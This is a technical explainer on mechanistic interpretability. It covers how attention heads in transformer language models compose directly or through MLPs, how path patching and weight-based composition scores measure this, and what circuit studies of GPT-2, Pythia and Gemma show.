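An analyst should therefore measure the shares at the receiver's input, before the softmax. Anyone who needs shares of an effect on attention or on the output should report them in both orders. Daniel and colleagues also describe averaging over all valid orders, which would give the direct path 33% here. They recommend reporting the spread as well, which in this case runs from 16% to 51%.

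### How large the interaction gets in trained models

Patching a path last is equivalent to starting from the counterfactual run and restoring only that path. In the example, restoring the direct path raises attention from 0.500 to 0.731. Patching a path first therefore amounts to corrupting a clean run, and patching it last to repairing a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and warn that they are not symmetric. Denoising can miss a component if the behaviour also needs another one, as in their "Nobel Peace" example, and noising can miss it if another component does the same job.

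Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the difference for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts. Corrupting the name mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, but restoring it in the counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575, nearly nine times as much. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads showed the opposite pattern. All of them ranked among the top 26 heads when corrupted, but restoring them had almost no effect, and only one stayed in the top 26.

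The order of replacements can even change the sign of an effect. Replacing the outputs of all heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the researchers had already replaced the circuit's heads.

In these experiments, the mediator is a whole head and the alternative route is everything that bypasses it. The experiments do not measure the interaction between a residual-only path and an MLP-mediated one, but the same algebra applies, and they show that interactions at the logits can be as large as the effects themselves. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change along one route, the size of the change along the other, and the maximum curvature of the function that turns the stream into the outcome. If that function is linear, the interaction is zero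 however large the changes are, which is why the shares add up at the receiver's input.

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to check circuit-finding methods against a known answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method for splitting effects could therefore look better than it is if researchers test it only on artificial models.

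The measured effect also depends on the choice of outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest internal quantities as metrics, such as a name mover's attention to the correct name, but attention weights are probabilities and share their drawbacks. They also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and used a ratio to express how much the subject's last token stands out. With one kind of corrupted prompt, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference; with another, it was 1.74 and 0.77. Logit difference is the better of the two, but a softmax and several more layers still separate it from a receiver in the middle of the network.

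### Several MLPs in series

When more than one MLP lies between the heads, the split into a direct and an MLP-mediated part still adds up at the receiver's input. The MLP-mediated part, however, does not divide neatly among the MLPs. Heads 7.9 and 9.9 have the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 between them, and the change in the receiver's input is

$$\delta + \Delta m_7 + \Delta m_8$$

All three terms come from one recomputed run. They group paths by the last MLP each path goes through, so $\Delta m_8$ includes both the path through layer 8 alone and the one through layers 7 and 8. This grouping is one of the simplifications that Daniel and colleagues propose for mediators in a chain, and it is exact at the receiver's input.

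When the analyst separates the two paths inside $\Delta m_8$, the order of patching matters again, because both paths feed the same nonlinear function. At the receiver's input, there are only two possible answers, depending on which path the analyst patches first. At the output, all four head-direct paths can interact, and Daniel and colleagues count 24 valid decompositions for two mediators, one for each order of the four paths. The 16 paths from 3.0 to 7.9 have about 21 trillion orders, which is too many to report.

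The sum above shows which MLPs deliver the change to the receiver, while freezing one MLP at a time shows which MLPs the change depends on. For example, if the layer 7 MLP writes a signal that only the layer 8 MLP uses, $\Delta m_7$ contributes nothing to the query of 9.9, but freezing the layer 7 MLP can still remove most of the effect.

The drops from freezing one MLP at a time also do not add up to the MLP-mediated total. Between heads 3.0 and 7.9, freezing any one of the four MLPs blocks eight of the 16 paths. The drops can add up to more than the total because the path through all four MLPs counts towards all four drops. They can also add up to less if two MLPs are redundant, so that a later MLP responds the same way to either one alone. Letting one MLP respond while freezing the other three helps to detect this redundancy, because it leaves only the residual-only path and the path through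 that MLP alone.

### Measurement errors

**Layer norm rescaling.** If patching the sender lowers the number by which layer norm divides the stream, everything else in the stream reaches the receiver slightly amplified. The frozen run then counts this amplification as part of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for what happens when the receiver is the output layer:

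$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the patch, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to the logit. For a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3, which can offset much of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, looking at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on another text lowered the divisor on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros lowered the divisor on all of them. Across several models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda call this figure a rough indication.

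This error keeps the direct and MLP-mediated parts from adding up to the total effect at the receiver's query, key or value. Freezing the receiver's layer norm removes it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) holds the layer norm's divisor fixed for the same reason when calculating direct effects on the logits. The analyst can report the effect of rescaling separately.

**Frozen MLPs inconsistent with the stream.** In the frozen run for a duplicate-token head, the head's new output indicates that no name has occurred twice, while the MLPs' outputs still reflect a repeated name. No prompt produces this combination, so the model never learned to respond to it. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically in such states. A typical sign is that the receiver attends strongly to a position it ignores on both the original and counterfactual prompts. Another is that the result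 changes a lot from one counterfactual prompt to the next.

The frozen run avoids this error at the receiver's input, because the receiver's response up to that point is linear. Freezing a single MLP in a series can introduce it, because the later MLPs then respond to a mixture of old and new inputs. Using the same counterfactual prompt for every patched path reduces the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with three components that compute the same function and a later one that averages them. The average is a value that the model could produce on a real prompt if all three get the same counterfactual input, but generally not if each gets a different one.

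An MLP can write the negative of what the sender wrote, so the direct and MLP-mediated paths oppose each other. Suppose the residual-only path contributes 1 to the receiver's score and the MLP-mediated path contributes −0.7. The total is 0.3, so the shares are 333% and −233%. If the MLP-mediated path contributed −1, the total would be zero, the shares would be undefined, and an analyst who ran only the recomputed version would find no connection. The paths oppose each other whenever the frozen run shows a larger effect than the recomputed one. In these cases, signed amounts are easier to interpret than percentages.

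Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that one can treat two cancelling paths as jointly unimportant, but only for the prompts tested, because the cancellation may fail on others. Effects can also cancel across prompts if the MLP strengthens the sender's signal on some and weakens it on others. The MLP then appears to play no part on average, so the analyst should look at individual prompts too.

If another head between the sender and the receiver removes part of what the sender wrote, all three runs give misleading results, because they freeze that head. Suppose the sender writes a vector $v$ and the other head responds by writing $-0.7v$, so that the receiver gets $0.3v$. When the analyst replaces $v$ with zero, the frozen head still writes $-0.7v$, so the receiver's input changes by $v$. It would change by only $0.3v$ if the other head could respond. Running the patch again with nothing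 frozen, as in the "total-effect" version of path patching from *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, can reveal this problem. A much smaller effect in that run suggests that a head in between counteracts the sender, although that run also includes the effects of any heads that pass the signal on.

Components after the receiver can also hide an effect, which usually shows up as a large effect at the receiver and a small one at the logits. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer partly compensated, and MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit did so less. As a result, a layer's direct contribution to the answer poorly predicted the effect of replacing its output, except in the last layers. Rushing and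 Nanda traced some of this compensation to individual MLP neurons, but different neurons were responsible on different prompts. In the case they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

**Dependence on the replacement input.** In the constructed example, patching $a$ from 1 to −1 instead of 0 lowers the query from 3 to −1. The residual-only path accounts for 2 of this drop and the MLP for the other 2, because the neuron's output cannot fall below zero. The direct share rises from one third to one half, even though the network and original prompt are the same and the effect is still measured at the receiver's input.

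The replacement input also affects how much it matters whether heads are corrupted or restored. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of corrupting them and by the effect of restoring them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15.

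A less similar prompt is sometimes the better choice, though. With the names swapped, corrupting the four induction heads had so little effect that none ranked among the top 26, but with three unrelated names, head 5.5 ranked second. An analyst would need the less similar prompt to find the connection from 4.11 to 5.5 through its effect on the logits, and would have to expect a larger interaction.

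Replacing the sender's output with its average over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did in their knockouts, does not measure a natural direct or indirect effect of changing the prompt, because no single prompt produces that average. Repeating the paired measurement with at least two kinds of counterfactual prompt shows how much the direct and MLP-mediated shares depend on the choice of counterfactual.

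## Estimating composition without interventions

Patching measures an effect, but only for the chosen prompts, and every pair of heads needs its own runs. Two kinds of estimate take less compute and don't intervene on the model. An analyst can multiply the two heads' weight matrices, which requires no prompt, or use the activations from a single run to calculate what each earlier component contributed to a head's attention. Neither replaces patching the pair, because the weight product leaves out the MLPs, and the single-run methods either stop at an MLP or trace through it only for that prompt.

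### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the *composition score*, which measures how strongly one matrix reads what another writes:

$$\text{score}(R, S) = \frac{\lVert RS \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert S \rVert_F}$$

Here $S$ is the sender's OV matrix and $R$ is the receiver's input matrix, which is $W_{QK}^r$ for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition and $W_{OV}^r$ for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the directions that $S$ writes most strongly are those that $R$ reads most strongly. Dividing by the norms removes the scale of both matrices, so a head that writes very little can still score high.

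For a small made-up case, take a stream with two dimensions and a sender that writes three times as strongly along the first as along the second. Each of two possible receivers reads only one dimension:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of $S$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, and both receivers have norm 1. The product $R_1S$ has norm 3, so $R_1$ scores 0.95. The product $R_2S$ has norm 1, so $R_2$ scores 0.32.

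Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so these scores have to be compared with a baseline. If one matrix has a random orientation relative to the other, the mean squared score in a stream of $D$ dimensions is $1/D$, whatever the ranks of the matrices. A typical score is therefore about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The score for $R_2$ is well below chance, even though $R_2$ gets a signal from the sender. Trained heads are not randomly oriented, and many may share a few directions, so the scores of other heads in the same model are a better baseline than the scores of random matrices.

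Now we add an MLP between the heads, with a single ReLU neuron that reads the first dimension and writes to the second. If the sender's input is $(1, 1)$ and the rest of the stream is zero, the sender writes $(3, 1)$ and the MLP adds 3 to the second dimension. $R_2$ now gets 4 instead of 1, and 3 of that 4 comes through the MLP. The composition score for $R_2$ is still 0.32 because the formula doesn't include the MLP's weights.

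The score therefore covers only the residual-only path, and it shows only what the sender could pass to the receiver along that path. Whether the sender attends to anything relevant depends on the prompt. Weight products through transcoder features are an attempt to include the MLPs.

### Splitting a head into components

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues first computed the score for whole matrices in GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to use. Pairs of heads that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

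They then split the matrices by singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

$$W = \sum_{k} s_k \, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term, or component, reads one direction $v_k$ and writes one direction $u_k$ with strength $s_k$. The OV and QK matrices of a GPT-2 head have 64 components each. Merullo and colleagues number them from strongest to weakest, starting at zero, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6. In the two-dimensional example, the sender's weaker component scores 1 with $R_2$ and the stronger one scores 0, which shows a connection that was not apparent from the score of 0.32.

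Some arithmetic shows how much a whole-matrix score can hide at the size of GPT-2 small. Suppose that both heads have 64 equally strong components, and that the directions they do not share are randomly oriented. The approximate scores are:

| Directions the heads share | Whole sender | Sender's shared components | Sender's other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | – | 0.036 |
| One | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
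| All 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 | – |

A single perfectly shared direction barely raises the whole-matrix score, but its component stands out from the other 63. Real heads have components of unequal strength, so the figures would differ, but the whole-matrix score would still dilute a narrow channel.

In the model itself, component 8.6.2's score with the QK matrix of name mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the mean for head 8.6's components. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, whose scores with component 7.9.6 were far above the rest. On long sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones.

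*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers empirical and analytical evidence that singular vectors tend to align with features relevant to the head, provided that the model represents those features linearly. Linear algebra alone doesn't guarantee this alignment. For example, singular vectors have to be orthogonal to each other even when the directions the model uses are not.

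### Testing the components

Merullo and colleagues checked the components by editing the model's weights. They set one singular value of an S-inhibition head to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured the *inhibition score*, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing a head's highest-scoring component generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%. The exception was head 7.3, where removing the component had little effect on its own.

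These drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 components from one of four heads with similar functions. In another test, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring component of each S-inhibition head, and the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, the score fell to 0.04, so selecting components by singular value would have missed the signal.

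On 200 sentences, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes. Scaling it one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made head 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the signal is mostly about position.

To see whether the effect reached the model's answer, they patched only the inhibition subspaces between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences. The fractional logit difference decrease was 97.5%, so patching removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct name. The model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. For comparison, they cite earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, in which the same two measures were −8% and 0% for a baseline direction, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for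 the task.

The interventions show that the components matter, but not that they act along the residual-only path. Editing head 8.6 in a full model run also changes the layer 8 MLP's output before head 9.9 computes its query. The high composition score makes a residual-only route plausible, but the drop in inhibition combines the effects of that route and the one through the MLP. No other head lies between 8.6 and 9.9, so repeating the edit with the layer 8 MLP frozen would separate the two effects.

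A high score also does not mean that a task uses the connection. Merullo and colleagues searched all earlier heads for components that match 9.9's QK matrix, and the highest-scoring one was 8.3.0, which is not part of the IOI circuit. Removing it changed the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After a sentence that mentions a book, the head gave "book" about 35% of its attention if the following verb suited the noun, as "reading" does, and about 5% if the verb did not. Steering the model along 8.3.0 raised 9.9's attention to the word 8.3 attended to, from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. The weights identified a connection worth investigating, but finding out what it does still required running the model on prompts.

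Models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so no single QK matrix gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. Merullo and colleagues therefore could not compute Q- and K-composition scores for such models. An analyst could compute a separate score for each distance between tokens. V-composition involves no rotation, and in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, Merullo and colleagues found an induction head that has a high V-composition score with the main component of the S-inhibition head 6.6.

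### The missing outlier in K-composition

The method failed on the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, which Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. No component stood out. Merullo and colleagues did not explain why, but they gave this result as their reason for concentrating on queries and values.

One possible reason is that an MLP mediates the connection. If head 5.5 relies on the layer 4 MLP's response to head 4.11, the directions 4.11 writes need not match the ones 5.5's keys read, so the score can stay near the baseline however strong the connection is.

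The signal could also travel along the residual-only path but occupy many dimensions. Comparing components with each other would then miss it, because that comparison can only detect a narrow channel. An S-inhibition head in the IOI task needs only one dimension to indicate the first name or the second, but a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before. In the last row of the table above, the heads share all 64 directions and every component scores the same, so none is an outlier.

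The missing outlier is consistent with both explanations, and both could be partly right. A whole-matrix score well above that of comparable pairs would be evidence for a wide residual-only channel, though it would not rule out a contribution from the MLP. The paired measurement at 5.5's keys would be a more direct test. The negative result concerns a single pair of heads, so it is not evidence that K-composition usually runs through MLPs.

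### Treating the first MLP as part of the embedding

The composition score does not depend on any token, so to find out what a connection does to particular tokens, an analyst has to multiply the weights by vectors that represent them. Token embeddings are the natural choice in an attention-only model. But in GPT-2, every head after the first layer receives the embedding plus the first MLP's output, so the raw embedding may be a poor guide to what those heads read.

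Researchers therefore often count the first MLP as part of the embedding. Wang and colleagues did so in their copy score, which tests whether a head copies the token it attends to. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into scores for output tokens. The head passes if the name is among the highest-scoring tokens. Merullo and colleagues used a version in which the name had to score highest, and found that name mover 9.9 passed every time and head 8.3 never did.

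For an analysis from weights alone, one can replace the embedding $e_t$ of each token with

$$\tilde e_t = e_t + m_0(e_t)$$

where $m_0$ is the first MLP, including its layer normalisation. The function is nonlinear, but the vocabulary is finite, so the analyst can compute one vector per token and store them all. The expression $\tilde e_t^\top W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^s \tilde e_{t'}$ then estimates how strongly a receiver at token $t$ responds to a position where the sender has copied from token $t'$.

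In GPT-2 this is an approximation, because the first MLP also gets position embeddings and the outputs of the first layer's heads. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream from a run of the model, which includes both inputs but makes the result depend on the prompts. In Pythia, the first MLP gets neither input, so the stored vectors are exact.

The shortcut is reasonable when the sender is in layer 1 or later, because the first MLP then comes before both heads. It is misleading for a sender in the first layer of GPT-2, such as duplicate-token head 0.1, because the first MLP lies between 0.1 and its receivers, and the MLP's response to 0.1 is part of the composition the analyst wants to measure. The shortcut also leaves out every later MLP, including the one between 4.11 and 5.5.

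### Finding what caused a head's attention

Other methods start from the activations of a single run. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used SVD this way to identify low-dimensional signals between heads in the IOI task, and found that these signals affect both the heads' attention and the model's performance. Franco and Crovella (2025) generalized the idea in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for a small set of earlier components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

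The softmax makes this difficult, since attention to one position depends on the scores of all the others. A poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes a linear substitute called relative attention. It is the score of the attended position $p$ minus the average score of the other positions:

$$a_{ip} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq p} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax and $n$ is the number of positions that the head can attend to. Because the expression is linear, Franco and Crovella can divide it exactly among the components of the QK matrix. They keep the smallest set of components that accounts for the total, then do the same for the heads, MLPs and embeddings that wrote to those components' directions.

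A newer version, ACC++, gives considerably different results. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that the linear substitute had added spurious components to the circuits. ACC++ treats each pairing of an earlier component with one singular direction as a separate candidate. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight the position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. ACC++ then continues tracing from the heads it has found.

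On IOI, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Agreement with published circuits stayed about the same. A count of the signals that come from MLPs in the 2025 circuits would therefore include many components that the newer method discards.

Franco and colleagues also found that most signals use only one singular direction, which fits the narrow channels in *Talking Heads*. The signals that reach the query of head 9.9 have roughly opposite directions depending on which of the two names comes first. Merullo and colleagues had produced the same reversal artificially by scaling a component up or down.

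In these graphs, an arrow from one head to another represents the residual-only path. The method removes part of the sender's output from the receiver's input and leaves the outputs of all other components, including the MLPs, unchanged. MLPs can appear as senders, but ACC++ does not identify what caused an MLP to write its signal, which Franco and colleagues list as a limitation.

Their example from Gemma-2 2B shows what this leaves out. The model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the traced circuit, head 16.3 combines "capital" with "is", and the MLP of layer 17 then writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 query for geographic associations and attend to "Dallas". Head 16.3 may well have influenced that MLP, which would make this a case of MLP-mediated Q-composition, but this can't be confirmed from the graph because it has no arrows into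 the MLP.

Franco and colleagues report the size of their graphs, but their main results do not include the share of senders that are MLPs. This share would be an imperfect measure of MLP-mediated composition, because an MLP that responds only to the current token counts as a sender even though no earlier head is involved.

### Following credit through the MLPs

UNPACK, a method from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), passes credit for a model's answer backwards through MLPs as well as attention heads. Chen and colleagues describe both heads and MLPs as sets of weighted values. A head's values come from token positions, and its weights are its attention. An MLP's values are its neurons' output vectors, and its weights are the neurons' activations. UNPACK fixes all these weights, or gates, at what they were in one run when it passes credit back.

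At a head, the method splits the credit equally among query, key and value, and then among the components that wrote each of them. At an MLP, it first splits the credit among the neurons. Each neuron $j$ passes its credit $I_j$ on to the earlier components in proportion to what they added to its input:

$$I_{j \to k} = I_j \, \frac{w_j \cdot c_k}{D_j}$$

Here $c_k$ is the vector that component $k$ wrote and $w_j$ is the neuron's input direction. The divisor $D_j$ is the sum of all the contributions $w_j \cdot c_k$, but its absolute value must be at least 0.8 times the sum of their absolute values. This keeps the credit from growing without limit when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The method therefore gives a definite amount of credit to a route from a head through an MLP to another head.

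This credit can differ from the effect that patching would measure. If a sender adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and the rest of the stream adds 3, the output is 5. The sender gets 40% of the credit, and removing it lowers the output by 2, which is also 40%. If the rest of the stream adds −1 instead, the output is 1. Removing the sender lowers the output by 100%, to 0, but the sender gets only 2/2.4, or 83%, of the credit. Without the limit on $D_j$, it would get 200%. Fixing the gates works well when the neuron stays active without the sender, but is unreliable when the sender switches it on.

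Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They started from the receivers in the circuit and ranked earlier heads by the credit they got through the relevant input:

| Receivers and input | Expected senders | Found | Median rank, without layer 0 | Median rank, with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, query | S-inhibition | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition, value | Duplicate-token | 95% | 1 | 1 |
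| S-inhibition, value | Induction | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Induction, key | Previous-token | 98% | 3 | 7 |

The method recovers the known connections and the type of composition. When Chen and colleagues looked at the name movers' keys instead of their queries, the S-inhibition heads dropped to a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48% of cases.

One weakness, shown in the last column, is that heads in the first layer get a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. On control sentences with three different names, the credit of duplicate-token head 3.0 at the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, but the credit of head 0.1, also a duplicate-token head, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues liken the first layer to a constant bias term and conclude that one must compare credit across prompts before interpreting it as part of the mechanism.

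The IOI rankings include only attention heads, so they do not show what share of the sources are MLPs. Head 4.11 got 2.9% of the credit at the induction heads and 0.5% on the control sentences, which suggests a connection specific to the task. But Chen and colleagues do not report how much of this credit passed through the layer 4 MLP, so the figures do not establish why 4.11 had no outlier.

MLPs do appear in a second test, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" that the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues had traced the circuit for this task by path patching and found that seven heads take their values partly from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3. When first-layer components were excluded, the highest-ranked of these three MLPs had a median rank of 2 among the sources of the heads' values. In the other direction, head 5.5 ranked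 second among the sources of the layer 8 MLP's input. These results confirm links from MLPs to heads and from heads to MLPs, but they do not establish a complete route from one head through an MLP to another head.

UNPACK could list such routes, because it records every component along a path. But a count of them would probably be too low, because the method drops any share of credit below 0.001 to keep the list manageable. A head divides its credit among the tokens of a short prompt, while an MLP in GPT-2 small divides it among 3,072 neurons. If an MLP with a credit of 1 spread it evenly, each neuron would get about 0.0003, and the method would drop every path through that MLP.

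## How much composition between heads runs through MLPs

Some composition between heads clearly runs through MLPs. The best-documented case is factual recall, where early heads gather the tokens of a name, MLPs look up facts about it, and later heads pick out the fact needed to answer the prompt. It is much less clear how common such routes are. There appears to be no published survey of what share of composition runs through MLPs across many pairs of heads, and much of the evidence that seems to suggest a high share is about other routes.

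### Routes that are easy to confuse

Heads and MLPs can follow each other in several orders, and only one of these is MLP-mediated composition:

| Route | What happens | Composition between heads? |
|---|---|---|
| Head → MLP → head | A head changes what an MLP writes, and this changes a later head's query, key or value | Yes |
| Head → MLP → output | A head brings in information, and an MLP turns it into a prediction | No, there is no receiving head |
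| MLP → head → MLP | A head moves one MLP's output to another position, where a later MLP processes it | No, there is only one head |

In the last steps of the greater-than circuit, which predicts the year a war ended, attention heads feed into MLPs, which feed into the output. The circuit shows that heads and MLPs work together, but these steps don't show how heads affect each other.

Longer chains can contain several of these routes. For example, MLP → head → MLP → head includes the route head → MLP → head. To establish that route, an experiment has to show that the MLP's output depends on the sender, that the receiver depends on the MLP's output, and that both dependencies involve the same signal. Most published experiments test only the link into the MLP or only the link out of it.

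### Removing MLPs in the IOI task

Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their circuit for indirect object identification, but they tested the effect of removing them from GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The intact model has a logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name. Removing the first MLP this way reverses the sign, so the model prefers the repeated name. Removing any other single MLP has little effect, but removing all of them except the first gives a logit difference of −1.1, about as low as removing the first alone.

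The model therefore needs its MLPs for this task. A model with no information about which name to choose would score the two names about equally, so a clearly negative difference suggests a more specific failure. Perhaps the model still copies names from the sentence but has lost the information about which one to avoid. The knockouts alone cannot confirm this, and they do not show that the MLPs carry the links between heads.

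The first MLP is unlikely to mediate most of these links, because it can only mediate composition from heads in the first layer. Only two of the 26 heads in the circuit, 0.1 and 0.10, are in that layer. Removing this MLP distorts the names before the other 24 heads process them.

The small effects of the other single knockouts are harder to interpret, because several MLPs may do the same job. Between heads in neighbouring layers, though, only one MLP could mediate the connection. Previous-token head 4.11 can reach induction head 5.5 only directly or through the layer 4 MLP. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself and removed head 4.11, the logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 1.75. If the layer 4 MLP carried everything that 4.11 passes to the induction heads in layer 5, we would expect removing that MLP to have a large effect too, but the effect was small. This is only weak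 evidence against full mediation, because the MLP knockouts used the whole model, where heads outside the circuit can compensate, while the figure for 4.11 comes from the circuit alone.

Removing eleven MLPs at once has the opposite problem, because it changes too much. It removes the MLPs' direct contributions to the output, their processing of individual tokens and their responses to every head. It also gives the heads inputs unlike any they received in training. Any of these changes could explain the −1.1. Testing one link requires removing only the MLPs' response to one sender, as in the paired measurement of frozen and recomputed MLPs.

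### Factual recall

The evidence from factual recall is stronger because researchers have traced the information from one stage to the next. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". The study used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

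They first looked at the last token of the subject ("Music" in this example). They converted the residual stream there into scores for output tokens and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose to almost 50% in the later layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. So the MLPs seem to add most of the information about the subject.

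Attention then usually extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the final position had the answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's representation, from before the MLPs had enriched it, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. The heads that extract the answer therefore depend on earlier processing at the subject's position, and the MLPs seem to do most of that processing.

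This supports the link from MLPs to later heads better than the link from earlier heads to MLPs. But the later heads may not always need the MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix maps the raw embedding of a subject token to the answer. Such a head could in principle produce the answer from the embedding alone, although when the model runs, the head reads a residual stream that many MLPs have already changed.

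*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, examined how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which sport a person plays, using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Neither "Tim" nor "Duncan" alone is enough to identify the basketball player Tim Duncan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can look up his sport.

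The team divided the process into three stages:

1. Heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. For names of two tokens, the result is roughly a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear function can recover the sport.
3. Head 16.20 extracts the sport and passes it to the final position.

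The researchers tested these stages by simplifying the model and checking how often it still identified the right sport. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the last name token with a linear readout built from the OV matrix of 16.20 and the output weights for the three sports. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages also lowered accuracy only slightly, so the lookup hardly depends on later heads. Combining their simplifications of the lookup gave 94% accuracy, or 85% if the lookup stopped after layer 6.

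This is the clearest case of head → MLP → head composition. The residual-only path from the first heads to 16.20 carries the combined name, but a linear function recovers the sport only poorly from it. Head 16.20's values are linear in the residual stream, apart from layer normalisation, so the MLPs have to look up the sport first. Path patching supports this, since the values of 16.20 depended mostly on MLP outputs at the last name token, with smaller contributions from a few heads.

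The same circuit also contains direct composition. The second to sixth most important heads for the final answer get much of their value input directly from what head 16.20 writes at the last name token. The Google DeepMind team patched only the path from each component to these heads' values, so this part of the effect runs along the residual-only path. One circuit can therefore use an MLP for one connection and bypass the MLPs for another.

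This case generalises only to a limited extent. The researchers chose athletes because they expected single name tokens to be insufficient, so a nonlinear step was likely from the outset. They also kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. And they tested whole stages, so their figures do not show how much of the composition between any one early head and head 16.20 runs through MLPs.

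#### Other models

Evidence from other models is broadly similar, but it is less clear about how much the MLP and attention layers each contribute. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of models that process both text and images, found that early MLP and attention layers were important at the entity's tokens, and middle-to-late layers of both types at the last tokens, in every language model it tested. It used attribution patching, which ranks components by importance but does not by itself identify the route between them.

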